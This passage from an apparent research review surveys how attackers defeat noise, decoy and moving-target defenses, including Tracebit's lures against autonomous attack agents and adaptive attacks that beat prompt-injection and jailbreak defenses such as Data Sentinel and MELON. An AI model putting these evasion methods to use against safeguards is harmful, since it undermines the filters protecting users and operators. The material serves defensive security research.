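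Some lures wasted the agent's time without protecting anything. One made GLM do real work on encrypted data, and its average time to a first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached one in all ten runs, as it had in all ten baseline runs. In another run, which involved 825 pages made up of the same six fragments, GLM recognized that a decoy interface was effectively endless.

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that such lures cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. The 91% is the fall in the average number of objectives reached per run, from 2.48 to 0.23, with all nine lures in place. The number of runs that reached any objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. The 23-fold increase is in model fees per objective, from $1.33 to $31.10, which is still a low price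 for a valuable database. Most of the increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives, since the fees themselves rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9.

Tracebit has a strong commercial interest in these results because it is building the lures into its products. It admits that it is "naturally biased", and in *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* it calls offensive AI agents an existential threat to companies like itself. Its method is still fairly careful. It compared each lure with a baseline for the same model and excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical fault, instead of counting them as successful defenses. Tracebit's later account of building its test range describes problems that included agents completing attacks its scoring code failed to recognize. An undetected error of that kind would exaggerate the benefit of any lure that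 pushes agents onto unusual routes.

Tracebit also tested plain warnings in an earlier benchmark of ten models and 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that just telling a model that deception may be present can dramatically reduce full compromise. According to hrbrmstr, Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Horizon3's questionnaire, and they leave open whether the test environment, the prompts or the kinds of deception explain the conflict. It may arise partly because an agent in a live attack spends effort on each target and may give some up when it becomes suspicious, whereas a model marking lines gives up nothing. The earlier trials with GPT-4o and those in *Honeyval* also gave conflicting results on the effect of warnings.

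An operator who knows about fake reports can tell its agents to ignore them, or to attack whatever they list. Tracebit gave every agent the same task, so its trial didn't test such instructions. They would probably restore many of the attacks that the fake reports prevented, but an agent that no longer avoids suspected canaries will also touch more of the genuine ones, which makes it more likely to be detected. In the earlier benchmark, canaries warned the defender first in 95.9% of the runs in which an agent gained administrator's rights, and the median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

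Agents can also get around fake reports by recognizing that they are fake. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in models' training data soon. Astra's results are consistent with both, but they can't show whether Astra had learned about such lures or was better at checking what it read.

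## Can an attacker average out the noise?

The fake reports in Tracebit's trial gave attackers false information. Noise leaves the true information in place but makes it harder to read, so an attacker who takes enough readings may be able to average it out. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers have been breaking each other's defenses for more than a decade. Averaging has defeated noise that only hides something. It has not defeated noise that changes how the model decides. A third use, in which defenders hand out noise to the public, has given the other side material to train on. (Testers also add noise to a model's own weights to find out what it may be concealing, but here the noise protects something.)

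### Fooling a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model makes a mistake. In a typical test, the attacker is allowed to change each color value in a picture by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person still sees a dog in the altered picture, but the model may label it a truck.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the change. The model's loss is a number that is high when its answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this tens or thousands of times. An attacker who can only send pictures to someone else's model can estimate useful directions from changes in its confidence scores.

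Random defenses disrupt this calculation. Before each answer, the model might randomly resize the picture or switch off some of its internal values. A gradient calculated for one random draw may then point the wrong way for the next. One such defense resized each picture and added a random border. Under the strongest attack its designers tried, the model correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They called an attack covering many more random draws "computationally impossible."

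### Attacking the average

The method that broke this defense is called expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned it against random defenses. Let f be the model, x the picture, y its true label, δ the attacker's change, L the loss, and t a random transformation drawn from the defender's distribution T. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the average loss as large as possible:

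E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], averaged over t drawn from T.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

(1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x + δ)), y).

The attacker doesn't need to know which draw the defender will make next, only how to make similar draws.

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1 and the noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of 10. The average of m independent readings has a standard error of 10/√m, so 400 readings reduce it to 0.5. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

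| Readings averaged | Standard error | Chance of moving the pixel the right way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 25 | 2 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% |

A defender who doubles the noise makes the attacker take four times as many readings. The extra readings are easy to take if the attacker has a copy of the model, and harder if each one is a query to a company that charges for queries or watches for odd ones. The defender could also return the same noisy answer whenever somebody repeats a question. Repeating the question would then reveal nothing new, but the noise would become a fixed part of the model, which an attacker could study like any other part.

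Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the random-resizing defense to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the model got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. Ten readings per step were also enough to reduce accuracy to zero for a defense that randomly switched off internal values.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, including these two. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Only three of the seven relied on randomness, so only those three results are evidence about noise. Accuracy fell to zero for all three. The other two defenses trained the model on adversarial examples, a form of hardening, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

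### Noise that a useful model learns to ignore

Many random defenses were weaker still. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five of them again without averaging at each step. Their attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, and on four of the five defenses they needed fewer gradient calculations than the original attacks. Against random resizing, they needed 200 calculations instead of 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps already averages the noise across those steps. Averaging at each step as well helped only when the noise was strong, and even then the gain could be modest. In one test with 1,000 calculations, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%.

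Strong noise also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Defenders usually retrain the model on noisy pictures until its accuracy recovers. But noise doesn't protect a model that gives the same answer with or without it. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, retraining raised accuracy on ordinary pictures above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

They prove that this trade-off exists in a simple case with two classes, centered at −1 and +1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The defense adds noise that also shifts every input by 1 on average. For an attack that moves an input by 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

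| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, classifier not adjusted | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Noise, adjusted, majority vote of many runs | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Even under attack, the defended classifier is right less often than the undefended one. It looks more robust by Gao and colleagues' measure, shown in the last column, only because the noise has already spoiled some of the answers that the attack would have changed. A majority vote restores the accuracy and removes the apparent benefit.

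### When readings are scarce

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise is more effective against an attacker who can only send queries, and only a limited number of them. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested noise inside the model against attackers who averaged five or ten queries at a time. Averaging weakened the defense even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but the defense kept some of its advantage.

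*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several noise defenses against an averaging attack that could make up to 10,000 queries per picture. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier defense and about 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defense, which rescales the model's raw scores by a random amount, reduced the attacker's success by at least about 45%. A wider range of random amounts reduced it further because the attacker needed more queries to recover the true scores, as the square-root rule predicts. The protection therefore lasts only as long as queries are limited.

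Randomness can even help an attacker who keeps trying, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). Suppose a picture fools the model on 5% of random draws. An attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a model without randomness would give the same answer every time. Repeated attempts help only if failures do the attacker little harm, as is the case for an operator with disposable agents.

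The paper's point about evaluators matters for reading the rest of this literature, because a researcher who averages too few draws will overrate a random defense. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the accuracy of its defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered the measured accuracy by about 6 points for the smallest attack and about 19 points for larger ones. For the largest attack, accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws, so the true figure is probably even lower.

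Averaging has had less success against a defense called diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to clean it up. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that attacks calculated for different random draws had little in common, with an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging made them only slightly more similar.

Averaging can work even when the correlation is low. In the worked example, two single readings would have a correlation of only about 0.01, yet averaging 400 of them is enough. The attack on purification may have used too few draws, since purification takes a lot of computing. According to the paper, averaging can also fail because the defender makes a fresh draw when the picture arrives. A change that works best on average can still fail on that draw, however many draws the attacker averaged.

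### Defenses that hold until somebody adapts

Defenses for language models have had similar trouble with attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce harmful material. For most of these defenses, attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations, which usually relied on a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack not tailored to the defense.

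Nasr and colleagues instead chose, for each defense, an attack they expected to work. One method followed gradients, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attacks over many rounds. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 people.

The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two defenses that mark or repeat trusted instructions had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack got past even the most resistant of four filters 71% of the time. On a selected group of tasks, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

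These defenses don't depend mainly on noise, but two resemble decoys. One, Data Sentinel, has a checking model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a missing key as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. The attack got past this check in every case. The other, MELON, runs the model a second time on a dummy task and looks for actions that occur in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the dummy task and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the dummy task secret helped the defender, but not enough to make the defense dependable.

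Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when testing filters they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They were testing whether a defense could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. The success rates therefore leave out failed attempts, any of which might raise an alarm on a live system. The results are strong evidence against relying on these defenses to block a determined attacker, but weaker evidence against using them to detect one.

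### A guarantee that survives full knowledge

Noise can also protect a model from an attacker who knows everything about it except the next random draw. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an ordinary one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

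Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change as long as the attacker's change to the picture is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

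R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, with each value running from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

The guarantee works because the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. Moving the picture slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. If there are only two possible answers, a change of size d can lower the leading answer's share to no less than

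Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and only a change of at least 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Averaging more draws gives the attacker a better estimate of the vote, but no number of draws lets it overturn the vote with a change smaller than 0.64.

This differs from the two-class example, where a majority vote removed the benefit of the noise, because the classifier in that example was linear. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged. Neural networks have jagged boundaries between classes, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that smoothing can move those boundaries farther from the picture.

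The guarantee lowers accuracy and requires much more computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. Without an attack, that model was right on 67% of pictures, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type. At a radius of 3, the guaranteed share fell to 12% and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds, while an answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Because the classifier estimates pA from samples, each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

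The protected region is also small. An attack that changes every color value in a 224-by-224 picture by 8 steps has a size of about 12, far outside even the radius of 3. Most of the attacks on random defenses described above were roughly this kind, so a certificate would not have covered them. The guarantee also does not cover larger edits such as rotating the picture. Inside the radius, an attacker may still be able to make the classifier abstain when the vote is close.

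A stable answer can also be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) made small changes to pictures that altered what people saw in them. One model with a robustness certificate matched people's new labels only 63% of the time, because it kept its old answer when it should have changed it.

The argument about perfect decoys is similar in form to this theorem, since it limits what any attacker can learn. The owner of a smoothed classifier can estimate pA and pB by running it, but a defender can't run a similar test to find out how different a decoy looks to every possible attacker.

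### Photographs that nobody can take back

Some people use noise against companies that train models on their pictures. Fawkes, a program released in July 2020, makes nearly invisible changes to a person's photographs before they post them. A face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs should fail to recognize the person in unaltered ones. By April 2021, people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

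*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary system failed to recognize people protected by the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everybody else. The researchers then ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the system on the altered and original versions together. After this training, it recognized protected people as reliably as it recognized the average person.

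The tools supplied as many perfectly labeled examples as needed, much as free honeypot software does. A separate detector trained in the same way found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and missed 0.2% of them, even for people who weren't in its training data.

A company could also wait for newer face-recognition models. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on a newer target, but it failed against another model that had come out a month earlier. People who had already posted photographs could not benefit from the update. When half of a person's pictures carried the old noise and half the new, the error rate on the newer target was only 6%.

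Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because once a company has copied a photograph, its owner can't change the noise in that copy, while the company can try every future model on it. In the language-model trials, the defender also had to commit first, and the attacker could adapt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used tidy collections of pictures with one protected person at a time, which probably made the company's task easier, but in a messier test the owner would still have to choose the noise first.

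### Art tools and a remover trained on their output

Two later tools try to protect artists from image generators. Glaze alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style, and Nightshade alters them so that the generator connects a word such as "mermaid" with the wrong kind of image. Their developers knew about the timing problem, and *Glaze* (2023) lists being future-proof as an inherent challenge.

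In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the tools' own output to learn what the noise looks like. LightShed estimates the pattern a tool added to a picture and subtracts it, which removed the noise effectively. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. A single LightShed model could also recognize noise from several tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) later used LightShed to study pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both, and found that the noise has a regular structure that remains detectable.

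Detection alone would not have defeated Nightshade. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that a company that filters out the altered pictures is doing what the artist wanted, which is not training on them. Removing the alterations is worse for the artist, because the company can then use the picture. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools still risk companies training on their work without consent.

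Keeping the method private gives limited protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that Glaze's developers declined to share code that would have allowed finer control of the test, so the researchers used the public program at its highest setting. Anyone can run the same program to generate training examples.

The Glaze team has also responded to attacks with updates, including one that it expected to resist removal methods better, according to *GLEAN* (2024). However, an update helps only with pictures that an artist has not yet posted. By 2026, general progress in AI had made it unnecessary to train a remover on the tools' output, much as it had helped attackers get past CAPTCHAs. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models could defeat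 the protection.

### Poisoned answers

AI companies have a similar worry about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on text from a more capable "teacher." This can be much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) proposes a way to keep the teacher's answers useful to readers while making them bad training material.

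A language model normally picks each token at random according to its estimated probabilities. Antidistillation sampling picks a token with probability proportional to

exp[(log p)/τ + λΔ],

where p is the teacher's own probability for the token and τ controls the ordinary randomness. Δ estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, and λ sets how much weight this gets. The defender doesn't know the real student, so it calculates Δ with a stand-in model.

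Noise aimed in this way worked much better than ordinary random sampling. In Savani and colleagues' main comparison, the teacher kept 70% accuracy on mathematics problems while the student ended up worse than if it had never trained on the answers. Ordinary random sampling had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the student's loss of accuracy at about 40% when the teacher loses 20%.

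Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) objected in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that such tests stop too early. They argued that a serious competitor would then train the student by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewards correct answers. They trained a small student on answers with three levels of poison.

| Poison | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Student after reinforcement learning |
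|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as an unpoisoned student |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as an unpoisoned student |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

At the low and mild levels, the student also did better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the poisoned answers were still worth collecting. The high level had a lasting effect, but only because it made the teacher so bad that there was little left to copy. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss is more than a company would accept.

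The damage fades because the grader gives the student correct feedback that doesn't come from the teacher, so the defender can't poison it. The result may not apply more widely, since the student had only half a billion parameters and learned mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Poison may last longer in subjects where the attacker has no reliable grader.

Javaheri and colleagues also tested a protection that companies already use, showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the whole text. After reinforcement learning, students trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries improved about as much as students trained on the original reasoning. To prevent this, a company would have to leave out more of what its customers want to read.

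### Noise around a decoy

How well noise protects a decoy on a network depends on how many readings an attacker can take before being caught. Suppose a decoy server replies 5 milliseconds later than a real one, and the defender adds random delays with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds to both. The noise is again ten times the signal, so an attacker who knows the real server's average reply time needs about 400 replies to measure the decoy's to within 2.5 milliseconds, half the difference. Collecting that many is easy for somebody testing a downloaded copy at home, but much harder on a monitored network, where a defense like Roh and colleagues' router may catch the attacker after a handful of requests.

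Adding delays only to the decoy would be a mistake, because the irregular timing would reveal it. Public tools for generating fake passwords or customer records carry the same risk as Fawkes and Nightshade. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might stop a company from applying what it learns about one person's noise to another's. Designing such randomness remains an open problem, and it would not stop a company that waits. A network defender is better placed than someone who has posted an altered photograph, because the defender can replace the decoys before the attacker returns.

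## Can the defender change faster than the attacker learns?

Moving a system or replacing a decoy makes some of an attacker's knowledge useless. When a server moves, its old address stops working, but its software still has the same flaws and the defender still chooses new addresses the same way. An attacker who learns those flaws, or how the addresses are chosen, can keep up with a defender who changes often.

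### What moves, and what moving costs

Cho and colleagues sort moving-target defenses into three kinds. Shuffling rearranges what is already there, for example by giving servers new network addresses. Diversity swaps in a component that does the same job differently, such as another database or operating system. Redundancy keeps several copies of a service or several routes to it. Shuffling alone leaves the software unchanged, so an attacker who can already break into the database only has to find it again.

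A defender can change a system on a schedule, after an alarm, or both. Frequent changes interrupt users and waste effort when nobody is attacking, while rare ones give an attacker time to work. Waiting for an alarm uses fewer resources but does nothing about an attacker who sets none off. Cho and colleagues describe a survey in which security experts rated 39 techniques on cost and effectiveness. The experts rated randomizing a program's memory layout or instruction set highest and randomizing the network lowest. The survey measured effectiveness only by how much extra work a technique made for the attacker.

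Legitimate users have to keep up with the moves too. Rizvi and Heidemann (2021), in *Chhoyhopper*, built a remote-login service that hops between internet addresses, and a user's software has to find the current one before it can connect. In a factory, even a short delay can do damage. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, tested a moving defense on a simulated water treatment plant, where a late command can leave a valve in the wrong position. Old addresses keep working for about 16 milliseconds after a move so that messages already on their way can arrive. A model of the plant also blocks any move that it predicts would bring the water levels or acidity too close to their alarm limits. The plant stayed within its limits in all 50 runs, whereas an earlier design broke them five times. (Zero in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% per run.)

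This system moves its addresses about every 160 seconds, which is slow compared with an automated attacker. A scanner that sends two probes a second can send 320 between moves, ten times the number of addresses in the pool.

### Searching for a host that moves

Suppose a host sits at one of 1,000 addresses, all equally likely, and an attacker tries one address at a time. If the host stays put, the attacker never has to try an address twice and needs (1 + 1,000)/2 = 500.5 probes on average. If the host jumps to a random address after every probe, each probe has a new 1-in-1,000 chance whatever the attacker has already tried, and the average rises to 1,000. After 1,000 probes, the attacker has found the moving host with probability

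1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

So even the fastest movement only doubles the attacker's average work. Slower movement does nearly as well. If the host moves after every k probes, the average is

1,000 − (k − 1)/2,

which is 950.5 for a move every 100 probes. Moving a hundred times as often adds only about 5% to the attacker's work, and users pay for every move.

A larger pool of addresses helps the defender far more than faster moves. Rizvi and Heidemann use IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which gives a standard network 2⁶⁴ addresses. Trying them all at a million a second would take over half a million years. Changing addresses adds no useful protection against guessing on such a network, but it does limit the damage if somebody leaks the address.

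Doubling the work also matters more when probes are risky, because connections are harder to replace than probes. If the defender notices one wrong probe in 100 and blocks the connection it came from, the attacker loses about five connections on average finding a fixed host and about ten finding one that moves constantly. In the water plant system, legitimate devices never contact the unused addresses, so a probe to one of them is as suspect as contact with a honeypot. The system slows and then blocks any source that makes several such probes within a minute. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues say that without this rule, movement in so small a pool would not delay an attacker. The full system cut the success rate of reconnaissance sweeps by 85%, though they acknowledge that a patient attacker with many source addresses can still map the network slowly.

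Movement can also interrupt an attack that takes many steps. Suppose the server has a 5% chance of moving before each step, and every move sends the attacker back to the start. A 20-step attack then finishes uninterrupted 36% of the time, and a 60-step attack 5% of the time. But changing the server's address alone rarely sends the attacker back to the start. A stolen password still works after the move, as does malicious software already installed on the server. The defender has to reset the server itself to undo this progress.

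### Learning the rule instead of the place

Each time the defender moves things, the agent's record of their locations goes out of date, but the rule that produces the moves may stay the same for years. The agent can keep that rule in its notes for the next attack.

Suppose a defender wipes a server clean every ten minutes, and an attacker, who can't see the wipes, breaks in again every ten minutes. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule controls the server half the time on average. One who has learned it breaks in just after each wipe and controls the server almost all the time. If the wipes still average one every ten minutes but come at random, so that the time since the last wipe doesn't help predict the next one, the attacker controls the server for 1 − 1/e of the time, or 63%, however long it studies the wipes. The fixed schedule is therefore better for the defender than random wipes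 until the attacker learns it, and much worse afterward.

*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) studied a similar game, FlipIt, in which two players secretly take a resource from each other. Its program learned the best response to an opponent with a fixed schedule and to one that moved at random in this way. A player using the best response to random moves still can't predict the next one.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues measured how well an attacker could learn a defender's rule for choosing addresses. The attacker trained a model on earlier moves to predict the next one. When the timing was regular and hosts stayed in their own part of the network, the model was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% by chance. When the defenders varied the interval by up to 25% and let hosts use the whole address pool at least every other move, accuracy fell to 8.3%. At one guess per move, the attacker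 would then need about twelve moves to guess correctly, up from about two. Guessing at random would take about 32, so part of the rule was probably still learnable.

Better randomness can't protect a moving defense from every attacker. In *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024) prove that, for any way of switching between configurations, some adaptive attacker makes the defender lose more than it would have by staying in the best single configuration throughout, and the gap grows in proportion to time.

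For example, suppose there are two configurations, and the attacker knows which one the defender is more likely to start in. If the defender starts there, the attacker attacks at every later step, wherever the defender moves. Otherwise, it never attacks. A defender who had stayed in the other configuration from the start would have lost nothing. The theorem therefore means that no moving defense is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed one against every attacker that adapts. It doesn't show that moving usually fails, because real attackers are unlikely to behave like this.

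### A game in which both sides train

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, trained an attacker as well as a defender. Their game has ten servers and lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the attacker can probe one server for a small cost. If it has already probed that server ρ times since the last reset, the next probe takes control with probability

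1 − e^(−0.05(ρ + 1)).

The attacker's first probe succeeds 5% of the time, and its tenth succeeds 39% of the time. The defender can reset one server per step, which removes the attacker and erases its progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. In the main version, the attacker also gains when servers are offline, so a defender who resets too often helps the attacker.

The attacker always knows which servers it controls, but it doesn't notice when the defender resets a server it doesn't control. Until it probes that server again, it may count on progress it has lost. In the main version, the defender sees every probe but never learns whether one succeeded. If the probes on a server stop, the attacker may have given up or may have taken over the server. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore also gave the defender the time since each server's last probe and last reset.

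They looked for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone. There are far too many strategies to list, so they used the double oracle method, which builds up a short list for each side. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds the best response to a given opponent. Starting from a few simple rules, the method goes through these steps:

1. Find the equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists. Each side may use a mix, choosing among its strategies with fixed probabilities.
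2. Hold the defender's mix fixed, train a new attacker against it, and add that attacker to the list.
3. Find the new equilibrium, hold the attacker's mix fixed, train a new defender against it, and add that defender to the list.
4. Repeat until new strategies bring no further gain.

This process is certain to reach an equilibrium if the oracles are exact and the number of strategies is finite. Eghtesad and colleagues trained their oracles by reinforcement learning, which finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee does not apply. Their results still settled after about four trainings per side, and were nearly the same when both lists began with only "do nothing."

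The table gives the defender's score, which is about 98 if nobody attacks and the defender never resets a server.

| Defender | Against three simple attackers | Against the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 47 to 86 | 72 |
| Resets a random server every four steps | 67 to 81 | 55 |
| Uses a simple rule based on counting probes | 89 to 93 | 91 |
| Uses the learned mix | 88 | 92 |

The learned attacker did serious damage to the defender that reset servers at random on a fixed schedule, and that defender did worse than one that did nothing. The learned defender held up well, but a simple rule did about as well. The rule may look better than it is, because the attacker in the last column had trained against other defenders and might have found a weakness in the rule with practice. The attacker had also specialized. It did less damage than two of the simple attackers against a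 defender that did nothing.

Making probes easier, as automation does, helped the attacker more than it hurt the defender. When the penalty per probe fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the attacker's equilibrium score rose from about 47 to 63, and the defender's fell by only one or two points.

Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, trained both sides in turn on a similar game with one server. They argue that the best strategies are simple threshold rules. The defender estimates the probability that the attacker is in control and resets the server when that estimate passes a threshold. When the penalty for probing was fairly high and the penalty for resetting was very low, the attacker never started probing. Probing became worthwhile as the reset penalty rose. When the probing penalty was at its lowest, the reset penalty made no difference to the attacker's threshold,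 so a low reset penalty may not deter an attacker that faces almost no penalty for probing.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) also uses the double oracle method with learned responses on both sides. Potteiger et al. (2026) point out in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* that the attacker in most such work can choose only from a fixed set of actions. The attacker in Eghtesad and colleagues' game, for example, can learn when and where to probe, but it can't discover a new way to break in.

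### Defenders that train alone

Training only the defender is simpler, but the defender may learn the habits of its practice opponents instead of a good general strategy. To avoid this, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, trained a defender in the FlipIt game against a pool of five rule-based attackers. They then tested it on seven attackers with different timings. It earned an average reward of 32, compared with 14 for a defender trained against one attacker at a time.

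The new attackers closely resembled the old ones, and the results depended on how closely. The defenders generally did best when the new attacker's interval was a multiple of the four steps used in training, and less well when it was six. The score of 32 also came from the best of three versions, and the other two scored 27 and 20.

Cadet and colleagues also added earlier copies of the trained player to its pool of opponents. It then did worse against the rule-based opponents. Two trained copies ended in a stalemate, each checking constantly and retaking the resource as soon as it lost control. Practice against a learning opponent can therefore make a defender worse against other opponents, at least in a game this simple.

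In the experiments that accompany the theorem, Bose and colleagues let the attackers respond to some extent. Their simulated website could switch between two programming languages and two databases, with a penalty for each switch, and the defender updated its beliefs about the attackers after every step. In the harder test, the attackers estimated the defender's habits from its past moves and chose whatever would hurt it most. The defender earned 15% more than the best of three alternatives and 52% more than random switching, but the attackers' abilities stayed fixed. Random switching also did well in some tests. Bose and colleagues suggest that a defender that learns can keep relying on outdated patterns, which attackers can exploit.

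### Decoys that grow as the attacker explores

A decoy can also change during an attack. Fixed lures had little effect in the *AgentSnare* trial. Agents ignored eight of the thirteen and spent only one or two actions on each of the others. Wang and colleagues therefore built a decoy that generates more of itself as the attacker explores.

The agent enters through what looks like a maintenance login for the website's server. When it asks for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a settings file, a small language model writes it to fit what the agent has done and seen so far. Ordinary code checks the new file against a ledger of every fact the decoy has already revealed, rejects contradictions, and saves the result. If the agent opens the file again, the code returns the saved version without calling the model. A second record limits what the agent can discover next. For example, a settings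 file can reveal a database password but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.

This design deals with the inconsistent and slow replies that gave away honeypots in *Honeyval*. The median reply takes about 0.16 seconds.

Wang and colleagues trained the builder, a small model, on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model proposed three possible fakes, and a simulated attacker gave four possible reactions to each. The program chose the fake that most often kept the attacker exploring the decoy, and continued from there. The builder learned to imitate the resulting 24,807 choices from 503 simulated attacks. They never retrained the simulated attacker, so the builder learned to keep one fixed opponent exploring.

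For the main test, agents running four other models attacked 15 web applications with known flaws. Each agent made three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. An attacker-application pair counts as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Defense | Tool calls absorbed by the decoy | Pairs exploited |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 of 60 |
| Thirteen fixed lures | – | 29 of 60 |
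| Cowrie, a honeypot with scripted replies | 15.6% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model | 28.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 0 of 60 |

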